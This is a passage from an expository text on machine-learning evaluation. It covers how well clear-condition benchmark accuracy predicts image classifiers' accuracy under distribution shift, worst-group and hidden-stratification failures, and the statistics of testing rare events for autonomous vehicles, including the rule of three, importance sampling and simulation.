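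accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

The probit of the accuracy is then (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which rises linearly with skill s. The same is true of any second test set with its own μ and σ, so the two probits are linear in each other. A harder test set lowers every network's accuracy without changing the networks' order.

The researchers present this only as an illustration, and it relies on the strong assumption that one number describes everything a network can do. A network that recognises cats by their fur and one that recognises them by their outline could have the same skill on clear photographs but very different skill in noise. If networks differ in that way, the model no longer implies that their ranking on clear photographs will hold in noise.

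### Where the line is tight and where it fails

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how far the pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and much older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image based on the training images most similar to it. For each model, they plotted the probit of its accuracy on ordinary test images against the probit of its accuracy on shifted ones. They measured R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for. An R² of 1 means every model lies exactly on the line.

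| Training images | New condition | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images collected the same way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite photographs | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Computer-rendered objects | Changed lighting and textures | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial brightness | 0.940 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
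| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Miller and colleagues varied model size, stopped training early, and trained on as little as 1% of the images. Each change moved models up or down the same line relating benchmark accuracy to accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images.

The fog result is the best support in this research for the third premise. Across 790 models, accuracy on clear images closely predicted accuracy in fog, so a buyer could have ranked most of the models correctly without any foggy images. But the images were only 32 pixels square, and a program had added the fog.

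Accuracy on clear images can predict accuracy well under one kind of degradation and poorly under another. Gaussian noise alters each pixel independently, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together. When Miller and colleagues added noise with the same correlations as the CIFAR-10 images, the R² between accuracy on clear images and accuracy on noisy ones rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This agrees with their mathematical model, in which the two accuracies fall on a line if the shift scales up the variation in the data equally in every direction. Independent noise adds proportionally most where photographs vary least, mainly in fine detail. Two networks with equal accuracy on clear images can depend on fine detail to different degrees, so they lose different amounts of accuracy. Every corruption gave a tighter line on ImageNet-C, so noise may be less of an exception for larger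 images.

Benchmark accuracy predicted accuracy under new conditions worst on Camelyon17, a medical test in which models judge whether a small image of tissue contains a tumour. The new condition is a hospital that supplied no training images, and hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph tissue. Accuracy on images from the familiar hospitals predicted neither a model's accuracy at the new hospital nor its rank among the other models. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The variation remained after the researchers averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

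### Effective robustness

If better networks usually do better everywhere, a network with high accuracy in fog may just be a good network, with no special ability to handle fog. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that separates the two. They first fit a line to standard networks, which had trained on ImageNet without any method for improving robustness. That line gives an expected shifted accuracy, β(x), for a network with ordinary accuracy x. The effective robustness of a network f is the difference between its actual and expected accuracy:

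effective robustness(f) = shifted accuracy(f) − β(ordinary accuracy(f)).

Suppose standard networks that score 80% on clear images average 67% in fog, and those that score 85% average 74%. Network B scores 85% on clear images and 74% in fog, so its effective robustness is zero. Retraining B with a method meant to help in fog produces network A, which scores 80% and 72%. A's effective robustness is 5 points, because standard networks with the same accuracy on clear images average only 67% in fog. But A makes more errors than B both in fog and on clear images.

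Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, which is how much a method changes accuracy under the shift (−2 points in this example). They found the same pattern in real networks when they tested them on groups of video frames that look almost identical to a person, scoring each network on the worst frame in each group. Networks trained to resist adversarial inputs had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection, but the average relative robustness among the ResNet-50 versions was −8.5 points. Accuracy under the shift matters more to a carmaker than distance from the line.

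The study covered 204 ImageNet networks. On unmodified photographs from new sources, almost none of the methods for improving robustness moved a network above the line. Training on much more data sometimes did, but only slightly. A network trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while the line predicted a loss of 8.6. Another network trained on the same extra images was slightly below the line.

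Robustness to artificial corruptions was also a poor predictor of robustness on real photographs. Among the non-standard networks, average accuracy on corrupted images had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. A better score on ImageNet-C is therefore little evidence of how a network will handle a new camera or city. Some corruptions, such as changes in brightness, were better predictors than others, but none predicted robustness consistently across the new test sets.

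### Familiar objects in unfamiliar settings

ObjectNet is a harder test than ImageNetV2. Contributors photographed ordinary objects in deliberately varied scenes and positions, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. ObjectNet shares 113 categories with ImageNet. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured an average ObjectNet accuracy of 25.9% for ResNet-50 networks that scored 75.9% on ImageNet. BiT, a larger network first trained on 300 million images, scored 52.0% on ObjectNet and 86.2% on ImageNet.

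The ImageNet figures cover all 1,000 categories, so comparing them with the ObjectNet figures measures the drop in accuracy only roughly. Some ObjectNet labels are also doubtful, although Taori and colleagues note that a large drop remains after allowing for them. A network with about 75% accuracy on ImageNet has only about 25% accuracy on ObjectNet, even though the ObjectNet pictures contain no fog or noise.

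ObjectNet is nevertheless good evidence that ImageNet accuracy predicts how networks rank under new conditions. In Taori and colleagues' tests, a straight line relating ImageNet accuracy to ObjectNet accuracy accounted for 95% of the variation between standard networks. A developer who chose the network with higher ImageNet accuracy would usually have chosen the one with higher ObjectNet accuracy too, but could still have badly misjudged whether it was accurate enough.

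Taori and colleagues also tested a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 mislabelled them. Networks with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on this set. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on the difficult photographs. These rapid gains are partly due to how the photographs were chosen. For the same reason, a fleet operator who builds a test from its current network's failures should expect the next network to improve on it quickly.

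### What web-scale models did to the line

A network trained on ImageNet may have learned regularities that hold only in that collection. To test this, Miller and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 pictures to networks trained on ImageNet, without any further training. These networks' accuracies formed a separate line and dropped less from the old CIFAR-10 pictures to the new ones. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on images of the same kind as the original test.

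They also tested two versions of CLIP, the model that learned from images and text on the web, giving it only written descriptions of the ten categories. CLIP scored slightly above the ordinary CIFAR-10 line but below the line for networks trained on ImageNet, so its advantage on this mild shift was small. Extra data could help much more on larger shifts. Taori and colleagues found an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points on paintings, sculptures and other renderings of ImageNet categories, perhaps because web collections include many such pictures.

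Developers often fine-tune a large model on images from their own task, which can undo the advantage. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 or satellite photographs, the results returned to the ordinary line. With wildlife photographs, the results stayed on a different line. The researchers also cite concurrent work in which networks gained accuracy during fine-tuning but lost effective robustness. A company that adapts a web-scale model to its own daytime footage could raise its benchmark score while losing some of the robustness for which it chose the model.

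The type of training data seems to matter more than the amount. Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, and the smaller sets lowered accuracy without changing effective robustness. Adding more pictures of the same kind moved a network along the line relating benchmark accuracy to accuracy under new conditions, while adding other kinds sometimes moved it off that line.

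It is also harder to know which conditions are new to recent models. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the standard tests of generalisation to new styles and settings are too easy for CLIP-like models, possibly because their training data included similar images. A web-scale model above the line may therefore have learned something general or trained on the supposedly new condition. Its rank is still somewhat informative, since models kept much the same order on LAION-C's unfamiliar distortions as on ImageNet-C.

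### Networks with the same score

The line in Miller and colleagues' plots covers models ranging from very weak to very strong. But an engineer usually has to choose between networks with almost the same benchmark score, and the evidence that the higher-scoring one will be more accurate under new conditions is much weaker.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting values and other chance events in training. They also fine-tuned BiT 30 times with different seeds. They tested all the networks on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

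| Images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |

The 50 ResNets have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images, but the standard deviation of their accuracy is 24 times as large on pixelated ones. If their accuracies on pixelated images follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between 15% and 24.5%. The researchers didn't find that the network with the best accuracy on ordinary images was more likely to be the best on corrupted ones. For every corruption they report, the confidence interval for the correlation between ordinary and corrupted accuracy included zero. High accuracy on one corruption didn't reliably predict high accuracy on another either.

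D'Amour and colleagues call such a training procedure *underspecified* because it can produce many networks that are equally accurate on ordinary test images but perform differently under other conditions. The training images don't determine which cues a network will use, so that depends on chance. This is consistent with the earlier explanation of why benchmark scores don't reveal unused cues. It also means that two networks trained by the same procedure may have learned different cues.

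This result and Miller and colleagues' line can both be true, because a large difference in benchmark accuracy can predict which model does better under new conditions even though a difference of a tenth of a point did not. Similarly, age predicts height very well among children from two to sixteen, but not among children born in the same month. In the table, BiT is 10 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images and between 12 and 41 points more accurate on every corruption.

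The researchers found a similar problem when they fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed. The copies differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Two of the copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities for every familiar camera, but their reliability differed noticeably for the new one. Replacing a car's camera could expose the same kind of difference, even if nobody changes the network's design or training data.

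### When the more accurate network does worse

Under some new conditions, the network with higher benchmark accuracy is the less accurate one. In an invented example, nearly all cyclists in a city ride in green lanes. A network that uses only the cyclist's shape finds 90% of cyclists both in the city and in the countryside. Another network also uses the green paint. It finds 95% in the city but only 70% on country roads, where the lack of paint makes it less likely to detect a cyclist. Choosing a network by its accuracy in the city would therefore give the worse one for the countryside. Researchers call a cue like the paint *spurious* because it goes with the right answer in the training images but not elsewhere.

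Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for cases in the Camelyon17 tissue images where higher accuracy on familiar data came with lower accuracy on new data. They took ten trained networks and retrained only the final layer of each, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 versions. With longer training, accuracy on familiar hospitals usually rose slightly and accuracy on the new hospital fell.

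To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues also trained final layers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed each layer to depend on different features. As accuracy at the familiar hospitals increased, accuracy at the new hospital first rose, then fell. They also found reversals, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets, using ordinary training methods.

A large earlier study had reported no such trade-off. Teney and colleagues argue that it missed the reversals because of the networks it compared. When they kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten starting networks together, the downward trends vanished, leaving a vertical streak of networks with the same ordinary accuracy but widely different accuracy at the new hospital. Developers commonly keep only the networks that score best on the benchmark, which also prevents them from discovering that a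 slightly worse one would have handled the new condition better.

The size of the shift probably matters. Teney and colleagues suggest that under small shifts, such as the one to ImageNetV2, most cues stay valid and accuracy under the new conditions rises with benchmark accuracy. With larger shifts, more cues become misleading and the relation can disappear or reverse, and in extreme conditions every network does badly. They call this ordering informal and say that it is difficult to estimate how often reversals occur. Their clearest pattern comes from networks with unusual final layers, so it shows that a trade-off between the two accuracies is possible, but not that a buyer comparing ordinary products will often encounter one.

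Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify one set of circumstances that reverses the usual positive relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under new conditions. They used satellite photographs in which the region partly predicted the label, and gave each training image a wrong label with probability one half. They trained more than 400 networks with different designs and settings. Among networks that had memorised every training label, including the wrong ones, higher ordinary accuracy went with lower accuracy on the shifted images. The relation was positive without the wrong labels, and positive but weaker for networks that had trained on the wrong labels without memorising all of them.

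The proposed explanation is that a network can't derive a wrong label from the real content of the image, so it has to memorise the label using irrelevant details, which change under new conditions. In a simpler simulation, when some labels were wrong, more training data raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy under new conditions, because the number of wrong labels grew with the data.

A 50% chance of a wrong label is far above the error rates that audits have found in ImageNet as a whole, so the experiment isn't evidence that ordinary benchmarks rank networks backwards. It does give developers reason to check how many training labels are wrong and whether the network has memorised them.

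### Testing for a line without labels

Checking whether networks' benchmark accuracy and their accuracy under a new condition fall along a line normally requires labelled images from that condition. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a method that doesn't need these labels and instead uses the share of images on which two networks give the same answer.

When networks' accuracy in a new condition is linearly related to their ordinary accuracy, agreement between pairs of networks tends to follow nearly the same line. An engineer can therefore run several networks on the ordinary test images and on unlabelled foggy ones, then plot each pair's agreement on the foggy images against its agreement on the ordinary ones. If the points form a line, the engineer can use its slope and intercept to estimate each network's accuracy in fog from its ordinary accuracy. If they don't, ordinary accuracy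 may be a poor guide to accuracy in fog.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that neither the linear relationship between benchmark accuracy and accuracy under new conditions nor the corresponding one for agreement between networks holds under every kind of shift. Estimating accuracy from agreement may well fail under severe degradation, because networks can agree on wrong answers. In Geirhos and colleagues' noise experiment, AlexNet and GoogLeNet both answered "bottle" so often that they must have agreed on more than three-quarters of the very noisy images, although only a small share showed bottles. That much agreement would wrongly suggest that both networks were reliable.

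An average can also hide changes in the mix of categories. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which studies tables of data instead of images, fits its lines to an F1 score averaged over categories as well as to accuracy, because a shift often comes with unequal numbers in each category and accuracy may not be sensitive enough to this. In fog, a network could stay on the accuracy line because it still recognises cars, even if it misses most pedestrians.

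### What an engineer can infer

Suppose two networks were developed with similar data and methods, and one scores 10 points higher on a clear-weather benchmark. That network will probably also be more accurate in mild fog, at a new location or in next year's traffic. If the gap is half a point, the benchmark gives almost no reason to prefer either network. Higher benchmark accuracy is also weaker evidence when the new condition changes which cues are reliable, as sensor noise or a new camera can.

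Accuracy under new conditions has to be measured directly. Even for ImageNetV2, where the order of the networks hardly changed, no one could have predicted from the original scores whether accuracy would fall by 3 points or 12, because the drop depended on how often workers had picked the pictures. About 400 independently chosen, labelled foggy images are enough to estimate one network's average accuracy in that fog to within five points. Once an engineer has tested several networks on these images and found a linear relationship between benchmark accuracy and accuracy in fog, that relationship can help predict how the next network will do in similar fog.

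If nobody has sampled a condition, there is no fitted line for predicting accuracy in it from accuracy on clear images. The fit was tight for artificial fog and loose for noise, even though both used the same 32-pixel photographs, and an engineer could not have predicted that difference from accuracy on clear images. A ranking from clear weather is therefore a reasonable first guess about which network to test, but it isn't evidence that the network can detect a pedestrian against low sun.

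## Rare cases hidden in the average and the testing they require

The fourth premise is that the test contains enough rare cases to reveal failures. Accuracy in clear weather doesn't give a failure rate for fog, so someone has to count failures in fog directly. To do that with a benchmark, they need to know which images show fog and have enough of them.

### Worst-group accuracy

To find a network's worst-group accuracy, researchers divide the test images into groups, measure accuracy in each group and report the lowest figure. Unlike the average, this figure doesn't depend on how common that lowest-scoring group is.

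*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a set of images made by combining photographs of birds with photographs of places. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so the background is a useful cue that is sometimes wrong. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, and these rare images are not degraded.

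Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the usual way until it labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 of waterbirds on land. Its accuracy on test images averaged 97.3% but was only 60.0% in the worst group. If that group was waterbirds on land, at 1.2% of the images, its errors lowered the average by only about half a percentage point. They also trained a network to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up less than 1% of the training images. Its accuracy averaged 94.8% but was 41.1% in the worst group, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

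Ordinary training reduces the average error over all training images. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which reduces the error of the worst-performing group. Group DRO gives each group a weight, raises it when the group's error is high, and counts each image in proportion to its group's weight. But once a network has fitted every training image, no group has any training error left to reduce. Group DRO therefore worked much better when the researchers kept the network from fitting the training images perfectly, either by strongly penalising large parameter values or by stopping training early. The table gives test accuracy on Waterbirds in per cent.

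| Training method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8 | 6.7 |
| Group DRO | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Group DRO, strong penalty, extra weight for small groups | 93.7 | 90.5 |

Two of these networks have average accuracies of 93.8% and 93.7%, but one classifies 6.7% of its worst group correctly and the other 90.5%. A buyer who saw only the averages would have little reason to prefer either.

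Measuring worst-group accuracy takes more rare images than a random sample usually contains. For a similar network with a worst-group accuracy of 63.7%, Sagawa and colleagues report a standard error of 1.9 points, which implies the test had about 640 images in that group. With only 56 images, the standard error would have been more than 6 points. Group DRO also needs a group label on every training image. These labels were easy to provide for Waterbirds because the researchers had combined the birds and backgrounds themselves.

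### Groups that nobody labelled

Networks can fail in the same way on groups that their developers don't know about. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues named this problem *hidden stratification* in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different. If the labels don't distinguish them, a network can do badly on one kind while its overall score stays high.

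Their most worrying example is pneumothorax, in which air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse. They tested a network that other researchers had trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to the published result. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it, and guessing gives 0.5. A radiologist reviewing the errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test already had one. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

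The network had apparently learned to recognise the drain used to treat a pneumothorax. The patients who need the diagnosis are those without a drain, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless. Similarly, a road detector might recognise roadworks by their cones and miss a worker who is still setting them out.

These figures don't quite fit together. If the researchers compared both groups with the same X-rays of patients without the condition, the overall AUC should be about 0.91, the weighted average of 0.94 and 0.77. The difference between the groups is too large for this discrepancy to change the conclusion.

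Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also re-examined a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of all 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones, missing about four. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate on subtle fractures runs from roughly 3% to 25%. The test set was large enough to show that the network did worse on subtle fractures, but too small to measure precisely how much worse.

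They describe three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the subgroups in advance and label the test images accordingly. An expert can look for a pattern in the network's errors, as the radiologist did. Or a program can cluster the images by the values inside the network and flag clusters with many errors. Clustering would have pointed to the chest drains, which appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error one. But on a collection of bone X-rays, it barely separated the subgroups the researchers already knew about.

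### Whether a total represents its parts

*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes a single number for how well a benchmark's overall score represents its parts. The study used language benchmarks, not images, and tested 36 models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions. For each model, a program sorts the questions into 2 to 20 groups that the model answers in similar ways, then measures the accuracy in each group.

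Let w_i be group i's share of the questions, a_i the model's accuracy on it and μ the model's overall accuracy. Each of the k groups gets a mass

p_i proportional to w_i × exp(−((a_i − μ)/b)²),

where b sets how quickly a group loses mass as its accuracy moves away from μ, and the masses add up to one. The score, called HARMONY, is

HARMONY = −(sum over i of p_i × log p_i) / log k.

It equals 1 when the groups are the same size and the model is equally accurate on all of them, and it approaches 0 when one group dominates.

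Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that benchmarks differ widely in HARMONY. They then reduced the share of overrepresented groups by removing questions that were too similar to others. Accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks with high HARMONY, but it often shifted considerably on those with low HARMONY, such as PubMedQA, which asks about medical research. Overall accuracy on a low-HARMONY benchmark therefore depends heavily on how many questions of each kind its makers happened to include.

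HARMONY is less useful for finding a rare failure. Suppose 99.9% of a test's images are clear and 0.1% are foggy, and a network labels 99% of the clear ones correctly. By the formula above, HARMONY is about 0.011 if the network is just as accurate in fog, and about 0.002 if it gets every foggy image wrong. Either value is a good reason not to treat overall accuracy as representative of fog, but an engineer still has to measure accuracy in fog to tell the two networks apart.

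### The rule of three

Suppose a network makes no errors at all on the rare cases in a test. The number of cases then determines how low its failure rate must be. Let p be the true failure rate per encounter and n the number of independent encounters. The chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n, and the highest rate that remains plausible is the one at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

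n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

p ≈ 3/n,

because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a run without failures would occur less than one time in twenty. This result is called the rule of three, and 3/n is the upper limit of the failure rate with 95% confidence.

Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it applies to subgroups too. If none of 3,000 patients has liver failure, the upper limit on the risk is 1 in 1,000 for patients in general, but if only 100 of them are over 80, the limit for that age group is 3 in 100.

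*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* notes that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian on the pavement drives past, and nothing unusual appears in its log. A report of no failures is therefore informative only if someone has labelled the footage or compared it with another sensor's data.

Suppose a carmaker wants to show that its network misses at most 1 in 10,000 of the pedestrians it encounters in fog. It needs 30,000 foggy encounters with no misses, about 47,000 with one miss, or about 63,000 with two. If it collects encounters at random and 0.1% of them are in fog, it needs about 30 million to get 30,000 in fog.

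The network also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. With a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, it would get through 30,000 encounters without a miss only 5% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true miss rate of about 1 in 285,000.

Ordinary benchmarks are far too small for this. If the same share of images were foggy, a random test of 100,000 images, the size of ImageNet's final test, would include about 100 from fog. A network could label them all correctly and still have an error rate of 3% in that fog. BDD100K has 13 foggy validation images, and a network with a perfect score on those could plausibly have an error rate of up to 21%. For a condition this rare, the fourth premise is false unless the makers deliberately collected more examples or the user can accept a failure rate of several per cent.

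An engineer who knows that a model scores well in clear weather has some evidence about fog, if accuracy in fog closely follows accuracy in clear weather. That evidence doesn't justify testing on fewer foggy encounters than the rule requires, because the lines that Miller and colleagues fitted relate the average accuracies of many models and aren't precise enough to distinguish a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000.

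### Why video frames don't count as trials

The rule of three requires independent trials, in which one result doesn't help to predict the next. Errors within an encounter tend to cluster, so the carmaker can't finish testing with 17 minutes of driving in fog, even though a camera that records 30 frames a second would produce 30,000 frames in that time.

If each encounter lasts three seconds, 30,000 frames show only about 333 pedestrians. A standard correction for clustered data estimates how many independent trials the frames are worth:

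effective number = total frames / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same encounter. With m = 90 and ρ = 0.5, the 30,000 frames are worth about 660 independent trials. A recording without any errors would then limit the miss rate to about 1 in 220 instead of 1 in 10,000.

Separate encounters can be related too. Pedestrians who pass on the same morning appear through the same density of fog and the same drops on the lens. If a fleet records 30,000 encounters on five foggy days, it has a lot of evidence about those days' fog but only five samples of how fog varies between days. Slightly thicker fog on a sixth day could make the network miss nearly every pedestrian.

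Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, point out that a run of errors on the same object is more dangerous than a single error and also much rarer. Measuring how often such runs happen therefore takes even more encounters.

### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the same kind of calculation for whole vehicles, with miles in place of encounters. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven. The table shows how many miles automated vehicles would need to drive to support each of three claims with 95% confidence.

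| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after a test without failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

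The figure of 275 million miles again comes from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles.

The last row comes from the formula

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ))²,

where h is the human rate per mile and λ the vehicle's true rate. The 1.645 gives 95% confidence, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. As λ approaches h, the required distance grows without limit. If the vehicles were 5% safer than people instead of 20%, they would need to drive 215 billion miles to show it.

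Kalra and Paddock consider these figures optimistic because they were calculated as if the human rate were known exactly. Many injuries and crashes go unreported, and the death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. A lower confidence level would shorten the test. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% for components, and that level would cut the 30,000 foggy encounters to about 7,000, but a network exactly at the limit would then pass half the time.

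Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Commercial fleets have since driven far more, but fog makes up the same small share of those miles if the mix of weather hasn't changed. To show that its death rate in fog is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 275 million foggy miles without a death. If 0.1% of its driving is in fog, it would have to drive 275 billion miles in total. But people probably have more fatal crashes per mile in fog than in clear weather, so a fair human standard for fog would be easier to meet.

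Testing perception on its own takes far less driving, because missed pedestrians are much more common than deaths. A carmaker could collect 30,000 encounters with pedestrians in fog, but the result would not show how many misses lead to a crash, which also depends on the car's speed, its other sensors and what the pedestrian does.

### The curse of rarity

Rarity makes training harder as well as testing. Safety-critical events are so uncommon that ordinary driving data contain very little information about them, a problem Liu and Feng call the *curse of rarity*. The problem gets worse as a system improves, because a safer car produces fewer failures to learn from.

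They analyse the step in which a training program uses a batch of examples to estimate which way to move each parameter. Suppose a share P of the examples are safety-critical, and the ordinary ones contribute nothing to the estimate on average. The ordinary examples still add random noise, because their contributions cancel out only over a very large number of examples. Under some further assumptions, the variance of the estimate is at least 1/P times what it would be if the program ignored the ordinary examples. If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large.

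Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential only because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, as −log10 P. The variance is inversely proportional to P, so it doubles when an event is half as common.

The theorem probably overstates the problem for perception, because it assumes that ordinary examples teach the network nothing about the critical ones. That assumption roughly holds for Liu and Feng's own example, a program that learns to steer simulated cars into the path of a vehicle under test, since ordinary traffic is of little use for learning to do that. But a clear photograph of a pedestrian does help a network recognise pedestrians in fog. The imbalance is still severe. Liu and Feng say that in driving perception, ordinary examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for correcting an imbalance usually cope with less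 than a thousand to one.

### Collecting rare cases on purpose

The most direct remedy is to send cars to places where fog is common. In *stratified* collection, engineers decide in advance which conditions matter, collect enough examples of each and measure the failure rate for each separately. The carmaker then needs 30,000 foggy encounters instead of 30 million random ones. It can still calculate an overall failure rate by weighting the rate for each condition by that condition's share of actual driving.

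This assumes that the fog in the collection is like the fog that customers will meet. A team that films fog only on one coast road at midday can't tell how the network performs in fog elsewhere or at other times. Conditions also occur together, and ten yes-or-no conditions, such as fog, night and a wet road, have 1,024 combinations. Collecting 30,000 encounters for each combination would take about 31 million encounters, roughly as many as random sampling needed for fog alone. Engineers therefore test only some combinations and have to assume that the network performs as expected in the others.

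*Importance sampling* also tests rare conditions more often than they occur, and then corrects for this by counting each failure in proportion to how common its condition really is. If P(x) is the probability of situation x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test,

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum over failures of P(x)/q(x).

Suppose half of 10,000 test encounters are in fog, although the real share is 0.1%. Each failure in fog then counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure, and each failure in clear weather as 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If the network fails 100 times in fog and 5 times in clear weather, the estimated overall failure rate is (100 × 0.002 + 5 × 1.998)/10,000, or about 0.10%. The test also measures the failure rate in fog, 2%, from 5,000 encounters instead of the ten or so expected in a random sample.

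The method needs a good estimate of P(x), and q(x) must be above zero wherever the system can fail. If the test never includes low sun, failures in low sun add nothing to the sum, and the estimated failure rate is too low with no sign of a problem. Long, complicated situations are also difficult because the weight for a whole drive is a product of many ratios, one for each choice each vehicle makes, and a few enormous weights can dominate the result. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), an earlier version of their paper, cites work showing that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Liu and Feng say this is why most such tests have covered only short scenes with a few moving objects.

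### Simulated traffic

Engineers can create as many dangerous moments as they like in a simulator. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates the probability that, in standard traffic, the time left before a collision falls below a threshold. It doesn't try to prove that a car always behaves correctly, partly because correct behaviour is hard to define. For example, a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control lorry might be doing the right thing. The estimate depends on the model of standard traffic that the engineers put into the simulator.

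*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used importance sampling to make such tests much shorter. In the simulator, the surrounding cars drive normally most of the time, following a model built from recorded traffic. At moments chosen by a neural network, one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The researchers then weight each crash by how likely that sequence of events would have been in normal traffic.

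The curse of rarity made this network hard to train. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained a network to make the tested car crash as often as possible. It failed to learn from the full simulated data but succeeded once they dropped the 99.3% of time steps in which nothing critical was happening.

In the main simulation, each test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane motorway. In normal traffic, the car crashed about 1.6 times in 10 million tests, and the researchers needed 190 million tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. In the hostile traffic, it crashed about 3 times in 1,000 tests, and 91,000 tests gave the same precision. With the weighting, each of these crashes counted as about 1/20,000 of a crash on average, and the corrected rate matched the rate in normal traffic. The reduction in tests was about as large on a model of a real German roundabout.

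This is strong evidence that the shortcut works inside the simulator. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average the estimates equal those from their own simulation of normal traffic. If that simulation leaves out fog or a driver reversing on the motorway, the accelerated test does too.

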